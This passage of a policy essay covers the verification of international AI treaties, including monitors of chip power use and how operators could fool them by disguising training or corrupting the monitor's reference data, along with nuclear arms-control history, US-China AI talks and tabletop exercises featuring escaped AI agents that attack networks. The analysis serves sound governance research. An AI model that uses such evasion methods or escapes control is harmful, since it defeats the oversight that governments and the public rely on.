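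Nuclear critics therefore have good reason to object to treaties that would limit what a model can do. The difficulty of verifying such limits comes from a difference between models and missiles, so reading more arms-control history would not help the proposers remove it. They would need either much better tests or something else to inspect.

### Checking the inputs step by step

Computing hardware is the obvious thing to inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes how inspectors might account for all large-scale use of AI chips, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that a country has no hidden clusters, that its known clusters do no undeclared work, and that the declared work is what the operator claims and obeys the rules.

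Verification would begin with factories reporting each advanced chip they make. Inspectors would then trace a random sample from manufacture to destruction. Even a small sample could reveal a large diversion. Suppose a country had declared 4 million chips and secretly moved 100,000 of them, enough H100s to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Inspectors who asked to see 120 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But the sample would not include smuggled chips or chips from an undeclared factory, because they would not be on the list, so inspectors would also need satellite images and intelligence.

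The next task is to find out what the known chips are doing, where experiments have advanced most in the past year. In April 2026, Ansari complained in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from power use. Several researchers have since begun to fill this gap.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Accuracy fell when they disguised the training, but an additional check recovered most of the loss. Because the sensor belongs to the inspector, the operator cannot falsify its readings the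 way it could falsify readings from the chip's own software.

A second experiment, reported in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), reversed the approach by teaching a monitor only what the declared work looks like, so that anything else would set off an alarm. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if an operator corrupts the recording of permitted work that the monitor learned from, the monitor can miss forbidden training without giving any sign of trouble.

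At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Monitoring could still detect a large training run, because such a run uses thousands of chips at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, only about 30 chips would be in alarm at any moment, and a run on 10,000 would stand out clearly. The problem would be false alarms that are not independent. A routine software update could change the power pattern of every chip on the same afternoon, making it look like a huge secret training run.

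Fitting a sensor to every chip would also be a lot of work, so some researchers would rather measure the power use of a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the rhythm created when thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. In their simulations, an ordinary power meter detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes when the operator was not hiding them. The most effective disguise they found often worked for five minutes but usually failed over a whole day. In small-scale trials, it took two to four times the normal amount of computing to get the same result. However, all the power data came from a mathematical model, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could be mistaken for training.

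Their method would catch 87 percent of even the best-disguised runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If inspectors watched 200 data centers and judged each one daily, they would get about 73 false alarms a year. An AI treaty with a yearly inspection quota as small as those proposed in 1963 would need a way to dismiss most alarms without a visit.

Network traffic is an independent source of evidence. Baker and colleagues would attach devices to the cables between chips to record a random sample of the data passing through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring a cluster where the data center connects to the outside world. This would require far fewer devices but reveal less about what happens inside.

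Inspectors can tell from power and traffic that training is under way but not what the operator is training, so they would also need records. Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, a developer would declare its code, data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would rerun random segments of the training on a separate cluster that both sides trusted and check whether the results approximately matched. The developer would control what left the room housing the cluster, so inspectors could check the records without taking away a copy of the model. Researchers have not yet ruled out every way of forging such records, and nobody has built the trusted clusters.

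Chips could also help verify how a model was produced. A chip with secure boot runs only approved basic software, which could sign a certificate stating what code and data went into the model. Chipmakers already sell versions of the necessary features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But these features were never designed to withstand attacks by a government that owns the data center. Baker and colleagues report that researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of leading companies' chips. If a flaw is in the hardware, replacing the chips may be the only remedy, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

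Ansari suggests judging such hardware by the IAEA's standard, under which tampering should be hard to hide but need not be impossible. An IAEA seal does not stop a theft, but if it is broken, inspectors know where to look. AI researchers can adopt this standard almost unchanged, and it makes the engineering much easier.

Finally, inspectors would have to visit in person to look for missing chips and extra cables, open a few monitoring devices to check for tampering, and interview the staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower protection the measures closest to being ready, since neither requires new technology. How well they work depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are. A secret training run needs a fair number of engineers, but the Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and still broke a treaty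 for nearly two decades before its scale became clear.

Extra checks help little if a cheater can avoid them all by building a hidden cluster. The recent experiments have all improved monitoring of known buildings, but none of them helps find undeclared clusters.

They also look for training, but some of the activity that worries people most is inference. Most of the AI systems in a recursion would be running inference, and their power readings might look much like those of a busy chatbot service. Inspectors could still notice the experiments these systems ran, but a treaty that allowed unlimited inference would not cover much of the recursion.

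### How soon the tools could be ready

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least ready. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long, which may be enough for a government that regulates its own industry. Power meters can also identify a large computing site. But a tamper-resistant meter built into each chip to count operations exists only as a design. The H100 chip has internal counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's software can access them.

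Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. The total is five and a half to eight years from the day the companies commit. Sensors outside the chip could probably arrive sooner because inspectors could add them to existing data centers. However, the current experiments used one chip or a simulated building, and nobody has yet reported a trial in a working data center against a determined opponent.

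That schedule should worry treaty advocates. Baker and colleagues expect their chip-based and sensor-based methods to remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress. In a sudden crisis, governments would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers, satellite images and visits, as they did in the early years of nuclear arms control. Those methods might confirm that the largest data centers had shut down, but they would be much less useful for confirming that a running data center was obeying a limit.

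### How a compute threshold loses its meaning

Even perfect measurement would not settle where to set the limit, because developers learn every year to get the same performance from less computation. In War on the Rocks, Daley distinguishes this from cheating, since a developer could obey the limit exactly and still produce the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a result that takes C operations today will take

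C ÷ r^t

after t years. With a threefold improvement, a result that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. With a sixfold improvement, it would need about 4.6 × 10^23.

Estimates of r vary widely. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is a little under threefold a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3. In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year. A sixfold rate is therefore pessimistic but not absurd.

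The table shows what these rates imply for a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The chip numbers are for H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, with no allowance for faster hardware. The last column shows when the run would need only 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly what 2,000 H100s can do in two months. That is near the smallest scale for which Baker and colleagues designed their methods.

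| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Years until 4 × 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3 × 10^25 | About 12,000 | 4.6 |
| 3x | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 3,600 | 2.9 |
| 4x | 1.6 × 10^24 | About 1,500 | 2.3 |
| 6x | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 450 | 1.8 |

At $30,000 a chip, the hardware for a one-month run costs about $2.9 billion today. After three years it would cost about $107 million at the threefold rate and $13 million at the sixfold rate. Almost no one except large companies and governments could afford the first sum, but a moderately successful criminal organization could afford the last. In every row, the run also falls below the range of the monitoring methods before chips with built-in meters could be widespread, even on the fastest schedule.

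The table may overstate how quickly small groups catch up, because some improvements may help very large training runs much more than modest ones, and an outsider has to learn of a new method before using it. But the table leaves out faster chips and stolen models, which could help small groups catch up sooner.

Supporters of thresholds reply that governments can lower them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good precedent, because its members can update its lists of controlled chemicals without renegotiating the treaty. After Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to add that family of chemicals. That was quick for diplomacy, but over those 20 months, a threefold yearly gain in AI efficiency would have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about six. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads stayed the same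 for the treaty's whole 15-year life, but no compute threshold could stay fixed that long and remain effective. Drafters would be wiser to write a yearly reduction into the treaty and let members vote to suspend it than to require a new vote for each cut.

Industry, by contrast, will push to raise the threshold. Developers keep increasing the size of their largest runs, so a fixed threshold covers more ordinary commercial models every year. Ansari notes that experts have advised the European Union to raise the threshold in its AI Act from 10^25 operations to 10^26. That makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the most advanced models, but not if the aim is to keep a particular capability out of reach. A treaty that does not specify which aim it serves will face demands both to raise and to lower its threshold.

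Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^23 operations would also subject more organizations to inspection, and a rule that began as arms control between two governments would start to look like general supervision of computing. At the higher threshold, inspectors would deal with a handful of companies and some very large buildings, but at the lower one they would need to know about clusters of a few hundred chips, which universities, hospitals and banks might own for legitimate reasons.

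Governments could also cap the production or ownership of chips. A cap would stop more and faster hardware from adding to the gains in software efficiency, and inspectors could count chips at the factories. But existing chips could still run better software. A cluster that can complete one dangerous run a month today could complete 27 a month in three years if efficiency tripled annually. To slow that trend, governments would have to restrict the research itself, as the MIRI treaty would. Inspectors might be able to detect large experiments with new algorithms, which need many chips, but not ideas worked out on a whiteboard.

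Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems so that governments can understand each new danger and prepare defenses before it spreads. If the computing needs of a dangerous model take about three years to fall below the level inspectors can monitor, defenders would have about three years to prepare and may need most of that time. Software companies can repair a flaw within weeks, but new vaccines, better hospital ventilation and wider screening of DNA orders take years.

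## Diplomatic experience with small steps and comprehensive treaties

American officials took more than three years to turn the idea that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons into a single sentence that China would also publish. People who have negotiated with nuclear rivals therefore often want to begin with talks, notifications, hotlines and rules for handling incidents. Advocates of a treaty to halt superintelligence reply that these small steps leave the AI race unchanged, and that larger steps would come too late.

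Confidence-building measures are easier to agree on than arms limits because a government loses little if its rival behaves badly. If Moscow had ignored a message on the hotline, Washington would have been no worse off than before the line existed. Missile limits, unlike the hotline, need inspectors because Washington would have been weaker for keeping to a limit that Moscow was secretly breaking.

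### What the hotline and the naval rules achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The hotline set up in 1963 was a teletype link rather than a telephone, so that leaders could send exact words and translators could translate them carefully. It proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used the line to explain to Moscow why American carrier aircraft were suddenly heading toward the area.

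A hotline cannot stop something a government means to do. In December 1979 President Carter used the US-Soviet hotline to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, and the war lasted nine years. A hotline also helps only if someone decides to use it. In 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed Soviet commanders enough that they put some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert, but Moscow did not use the hotline to ask about the exercise.

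The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with the narrower problem of harassment between American and Soviet warships, which had gone on for years and included some collisions. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and refrain from simulated attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Dangerous encounters became less common, but the agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail. It also did not cover submerged submarines, which continued to collide. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

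The United States and China have had less success with crisis communication. Beijing has often treated it as a favor it can withdraw, whereas Moscow usually treated it as something both sides needed. Washington and Beijing signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, but when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the American ambassador had trouble getting Chinese officials to answer the phone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing also suspends military talks to show displeasure, as it did in August 2022 after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan.

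Contacts have since improved. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defense officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, and a maritime safety group met in Shanghai two weeks later. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

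### Small steps proposed for AI

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, both specialists in military technology, proposed confidence-building measures for military AI. The mildest were talks between scholars and between armed forces, and more openness about how each side tests its systems. They also proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous ships and aircraft, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Armed forces might mark autonomous vehicles so that others could recognize them, or keep them out of certain areas. For nuclear weapons, they suggested strict human control over launch decisions and a ban on uncrewed launch platforms.

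An agreement on autonomous incidents would need to differ in some ways from its naval model. A navy can discipline a reckless captain, and the other side can usually guess whether he was acting on orders, but when a drone behaves recklessly, its owner may not know why. A minimum-distance rule still works without access to the drone's software, because the other side can measure the distance.

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop in 2023 that applied the idea to AI companies as well as armed forces. The participants examined six kinds of measure: crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, published descriptions of models, watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content, joint safety testing and exercises, and sharing data and evaluations. Companies were already taking some of these measures, which makes the list realistic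 but also shows that some of them would require little change. Publishing a description of a model, for example, doesn't prevent a company from training a more dangerous one.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Human control of nuclear launch decisions was the first of these ideas that Washington and Beijing both endorsed. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials describe how this came about. Chris McGuire suggested in mid-2021, while at the White House, that the United States should promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions. He remembers people from the Defense Department finding the idea weird. A commission led by Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote the MAIM proposal, had recommended something similar that year.

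In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keep a human involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France followed. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, says it took a couple of years to get a similar statement from China. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi counts it as a win when the same sentence appears in both governments' accounts of a meeting, but says he "wouldn't call it an agreement."

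The joint sentence covers less than the American one because it leaves out the information on which a president decides. McGuire does not mind this omission, since he expects AI to be very useful throughout the early warning system and wants it there as long as the president still makes the decision. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, worries that commanders short of time might choose from a menu of responses written by an algorithm, so a human would be in the loop without exercising much judgment. He calls the principle necessary but insufficient, and would like technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

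Vaddi says that for the promise to be more than words, each country would have to understand how the other's armed forces use AI, which both keep secret. The smallest available step therefore has the same problem of access that makes treaties hard.

It was also an unusually easy step. McGuire thinks the United States would gain very little by taking the president out of the decision, so it gave up something it did not want. He and his colleagues looked for other military decisions that should always remain under human control, but found no line as clear, because automation promises large advantages almost everywhere else. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that small steps will add up, because even the second step would require an armed force to give up something useful.

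### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that meeting did not lead to a second round. New talks began in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place within the two countries' trade negotiations. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the talks. The governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House promised another meeting by November.

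The nearest nuclear precedent for the channel is a 1971 Soviet-American agreement, not the hotline. It required each government to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. If a Chinese company's AI system escaped and began attacking American banks, Beijing could similarly use an AI channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack and to help stop it. But American and Chinese officials still need to agree on which AI incidents are serious enough to report, a harder task than recognizing a nuclear explosion. They also depend on companies to tell them about incidents, and a government that reports an escape reveals that one of its companies has built a system that can escape.

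In a speech on November 10, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before releasing a system. Either subject would bear more directly on the companies developing AI than another declaration about military use would.

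The trade negotiations give the AI talks access to senior officials, but they also tie the talks to tariffs, so a dispute over soybeans could interrupt a discussion about loss of control over AI. Beijing also does not regard the dialogue as the center of its AI diplomacy. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

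The governments set the next round for November 27. The main result they had announced by then came from a November 19 meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an understanding that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions it. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) China's account says only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentions no limits on military systems.

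The Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the 2024 statement by Vaddi's modest standard, because the same sentence does not appear in both accounts. It also does not define a major operation or specify how much a human would have to do. Bessent's wording would permit a scenario Vaddi imagines for a future war, in which a president gives one blanket approval and autonomous systems already in the region then hit their assigned targets without the president approving each strike.

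The understanding also did not slow the race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead.

### The case for a comprehensive treaty

By contrast, the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI starts with broad restrictions. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the 10^24 limit is roughly a twentieth of that.

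Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility. That is a very low limit, since 16 chips cost about half a million dollars, but it is consistent with the limits on training. At 40 percent of full speed, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about 18 days, but would need nearly five years to reach the ban at 10^24.

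Under the draft treaty, inspectors would monitor chip factories and data centers and could demand access to suspicious sites. The ban on superintelligence research would also cover work that makes the treaty harder to verify. Members could enforce all these terms, with military strikes as a last resort. The draft would require more of governments than any nuclear treaty has, because no nuclear treaty limited what physicists could investigate.

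MIRI's drafters want a comprehensive treaty because they think partial measures would leave loopholes. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a good example. It left underground tests legal, and both superpowers conducted more tests after signing it than before. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout, which was a great benefit, but it also removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban.

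Even when small steps work, the danger can also grow faster than they reduce it. If an incident channel halves the chance that any one AI incident will lead to a military clash, but the number of serious incidents doubles in a year, the overall danger is unchanged. A limit on development could reduce the number of incidents. And if the worst danger is a superintelligence that nobody can stop, a message explaining to the rival government what has happened may not help either country.

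These worries have spread well beyond MIRI. In July 2026 leading technologists warned in the letter Pacing the Frontier, which Kimball cites, that AI research could soon be automated and might produce systems that people can neither understand nor control. In November Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the MAIM proposal and now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that humanity could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. He wants researchers to depart from the "default path", though the passages VOA quotes do not propose a treaty. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying this could not wait until 2027.

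The nuclear timetable supports their impatience, since almost nine years passed between the hotline and the first limits on long-range missiles. If the efficiency of AI training tripled every year, a run that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years, close to the level that MIRI would ban. After nine years it would need about 5 × 10^21, and 16 H100s could finish it in nine days. The trend may not last that long, but a treaty delayed by even four years would require monitoring far more clusters.

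### Whether small steps led to limits

Arms-control practitioners often speak as if confidence comes first and limits follow. The dates fit that story only in places.

| Small step | What it covered | Next limits between the same countries | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Emergency messages | A partial test ban two months later, and missile limits in 1972 | The Cuban crisis of 1962, then Soviet parity in missiles |
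| Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | Conduct of ships and aircraft | Missile limits the next day | Soviet parity in missiles |
| Stockholm Document, September 1986 | Notice and inspection of large military exercises in Europe | INF Treaty 15 months later | Gorbachev had taken power |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, September 1987 | Routine notifications between capitals | INF Treaty three months later | Gorbachev had taken power |
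| US-China maritime agreement, 1998 | Talks on safety at sea and in the air | None | China's arsenal more than doubled but remained much smaller |

The hotline and the test ban were both reactions to the Cuban crisis, so there is little reason to credit the hotline with the test ban. The hotline did not slow the missile race either. The Soviet Union had about 100 intercontinental missiles in 1963 and about 1,500 in 1972, more than the United States had. Soviet leaders could then accept a freeze without accepting inferiority, and American leaders had a reason to want one. The naval agreement came out of separate talks that happened to finish in the same week as the talks on the freeze.

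The Stockholm Document is better evidence for small steps. It gave foreign inspectors the right to visit large military exercises at short notice, and the Soviet Union could not refuse them. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise in August 1987, while diplomats were still negotiating the INF Treaty. Gorbachev's willingness to open up explains both agreements, but his generals learned from the first inspections that they could tolerate foreign inspectors. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent message rooms in Washington and Moscow, then carried the notifications that the INF Treaty and later treaties required. These small steps made arms limits easier to carry out, although they did not make the governments want them.

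Declarations have a weaker record. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" with helping to prepare the INF Treaty and the cuts of 1991. All five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT repeated the statement in January 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and no new limits followed. Trump, Xi and Putin repeated it again in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date and announced no arms-control talks. Deep cuts followed the statement only the first time, so Gorbachev's politics probably mattered much more than the words.

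If limits depend on parity, they will be hard to agree on for AI. China refuses to discuss limits on nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It could object for the same reason to a cap on chips that froze the present gap with the United States, while an American administration that regards its lead as a defense would not accept a cap that closed the gap. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by setting one training limit for everyone, but the United States would still start with more chips and better models.

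The test ban of 1963 is a more encouraging precedent, because the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons at the time. Both governments agreed to a partial ban anyway, in part because fallout harmed their own people regardless of whose bomb had caused it. The risk of losing control of AI could give governments a similar reason to agree. Nuclear specialists may underrate this possibility when they assume that the weaker side must catch up before an agreement is possible. But the evidence on loss of control is still much easier to dispute than the evidence on fallout, which could be measured in milk and in children's teeth.

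### Political will and preparation

The history also bears on Panda and McKeon's claim that politics, rather than the difficulty of verification, has been the main obstacle to arms control. On Bessent's account of American policy, the United States would want to stay ahead even if it and China could monitor each other perfectly. Vaddi gives another example, from his own field, of a preference that better inspection would not change. The United States might like an agreement that nobody will use AI to hunt nuclear-armed submarines, since it relies heavily on its own. But in a war it would want to find its enemies' submarines, so Vaddi doubts that it would give up the capability.

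Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi both thought AI guardrails were good, but VOA also reports that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. MIRI's drafters admit that the political will is lacking, but they still need to explain what would change that.

A crisis is the most likely reason governments would suddenly want an agreement, and the events of 1962 and 1963 suggest how to prepare for one. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The negotiators could move that fast partly because the American and British governments had published a draft of a limited ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and because both sides could check compliance from a distance. They gave up on a complete ban because they had not agreed on inspections. Governments that suddenly want an agreement are likely to sign whatever is ready.

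That is an argument for choosing small steps by what they would contribute to a larger treaty. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI proposed something close to this in 2025. They want governments first to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, and then to use it if a halt becomes necessary. A government could support building the switch without having decided whether to use it. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a broader initiative to bring governments, companies and security experts together before today's technical choices become hard to reverse.

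Some of the measures now under discussion would prepare for a treaty better than others. An incident channel with permanent staff could later carry the notices a treaty required, as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers did. If American and Chinese experts compared their methods for testing models, they would find out where their measurements disagreed before compliance depended on them. Another promise to keep humans involved would help much less unless it defined its terms. The two governments could also exchange lists of their largest data centers. This would reveal little, since satellites can already find buildings of that size, and inspectors would need the lists on the first day of any treaty that limited training.

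## Crisis exercises on an AI race

In a sudden AI crisis, officials might have a few days to work out what a rival had built and decide whether to negotiate, wait or attack. No government has yet faced that choice, so researchers have asked people to rehearse it in tabletop exercises, where players act as officials, read reports about an invented crisis and argue over what to do. These exercises can show whether people recognize a trigger, whom they blame for sabotage that nobody admits to, and which responses they turn to first.

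RAND calls its exercises on AGI "Day After" games. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers had used the format to study nuclear proliferation before RAND adapted it to computer warfare in the 1990s. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the AI version. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparing. In many sessions they play the president's senior national security officials, and a facilitator runs the meeting as the national security advisor. A scripted crisis unfolds over two turns, and the group recommends what the president should do.

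Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Together they spent more than 1,400 hours in the sessions, so a typical session had about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions.

### A claim of AGI and an unexplained attack

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six exercise sessions about a race with China. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

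Neither report was a clear trigger. The players had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. MAIM's critics doubt that a rival would recognize the decisive moment from outside, and in this scenario the players had trouble recognizing it even after an American company had announced it.

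The players' recommendations reflected their fears. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China down or speeding up American work. Those who emphasized safety would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. That should worry strategists, because following those procedures makes it likely that somebody will ask how China would retaliate.

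Many of the measures the players discussed were domestic. Players often wanted more capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they considered giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. A state with a strong AI industry can respond to a rival's progress by speeding up its own AI development instead of threatening sabotage.

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a huge cyberattack that the US government cannot trace. About a week later, investigators conclude that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are still spreading through the world's networks. Across four sessions, players proposed very different and often incompatible responses, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an escaped AI or someone else.

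This complicates the covert steps on MAIM's escalation ladder. If China quietly damaged an American training run, American officials might blame a software fault or an escaped model, and the sabotage would not work as a warning. They might also blame China for something an escaped model had done. Nuclear strategists have long worried about misread warnings, but they have usually been able to assume that a government or group was behind an attack.

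Once the players knew that the attacker was an AI, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, experts able to analyze a hostile model quickly, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. All of this would have to exist before the crisis began. They noted that most of the people able to analyze such a model worked for AI companies. Much of what they wanted overlaps with the resilience that Mazarr recommends, and none of it resembles deterrence.

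### Games with rival teams

In these two RAND scenarios, all the players advise the American president, and China's actions are scripted. Such an exercise can show what Americans might recommend, but not whether a threat would restrain China or how a clash would escalate. It also has no one playing the country that is behind in the race, which is the country that matters most to MAIM's forecast.

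Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) describe Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which rival teams run governments and technology companies. Facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years found that espionage and cyberattacks were common. Technology companies usually ended up racing each other while assuring governments that they cared about safety. Players reached international agreements, but cooperation was difficult and the agreements were often fragile.

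These games give some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states would readily use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. They give less support to the hope that this would deter anyone, because the teams spied on and hacked each other and the races went on. That evidence is weak, because players may not have announced in advance what would provoke them, as MAIM recommends doing, and facilitators probably remember dramatic sessions better than dull ones.

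The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, got a different result from crisis games in early 2023. Its players had experience in national security, and the organizers randomly varied how advanced the rival's AI was. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. That fits Fearon's view that AI would leave much of the nuclear balance as it is. But CSIS studied AI as an addition to military power. Players who disregard a rival's better targeting software might react differently to a report that the rival was months from superintelligence.

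Negotiation has gone badly in more than one kind of exercise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that players needed international cooperation to manage cross-border risks, but that talks were too slow to help during the crisis. This strengthens the case for preparing an agreement beforehand, as diplomats did with the partial test ban before the Cuban missile crisis. Governments in the exercises also depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. If officials do not know what a company in their own country has built, they will find it hard to reassure another government about it.

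### Why a game cannot give the odds of war

In 1983 an American war game called Proud Prophet ended in general nuclear war. No such war followed, but the game was useful because it showed officials how easily limited nuclear strikes could escalate. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the American government, cautions in its report on a Pacific Islands war game that even a series of war games cannot reliably predict events (MITRE 2023). Girven likewise says RAND's AI exercises are meant to prepare people, not to forecast.

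One reason is that the designers supply the crisis, so the exercise provides no evidence of how likely that crisis is. Suppose half of all groups recommended attacking China after learning of its moonshot, and a real president would follow their advice. The chance of an attack would be 1 percent if the chance of such a crisis were 2 percent, but 30 percent if the chance of the crisis were 60 percent.

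Each scenario has also been played in only a few sessions. Players in the same room influence each other, so a session with 13 players yields one decision rather than 13 independent ones. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers 119 participants but only ten sessions. The last column of the table below is hypothetical. It gives the highest underlying attack rate that would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with no attacks in any session of a series.

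| Exercise | Crisis | Sessions | Highest plausible rate after no attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Cyberattack by escaped AI agents | 4 | 53% |
| Two Moonshots | Chinese crash program and an American claim of AGI | 6 | 39% |
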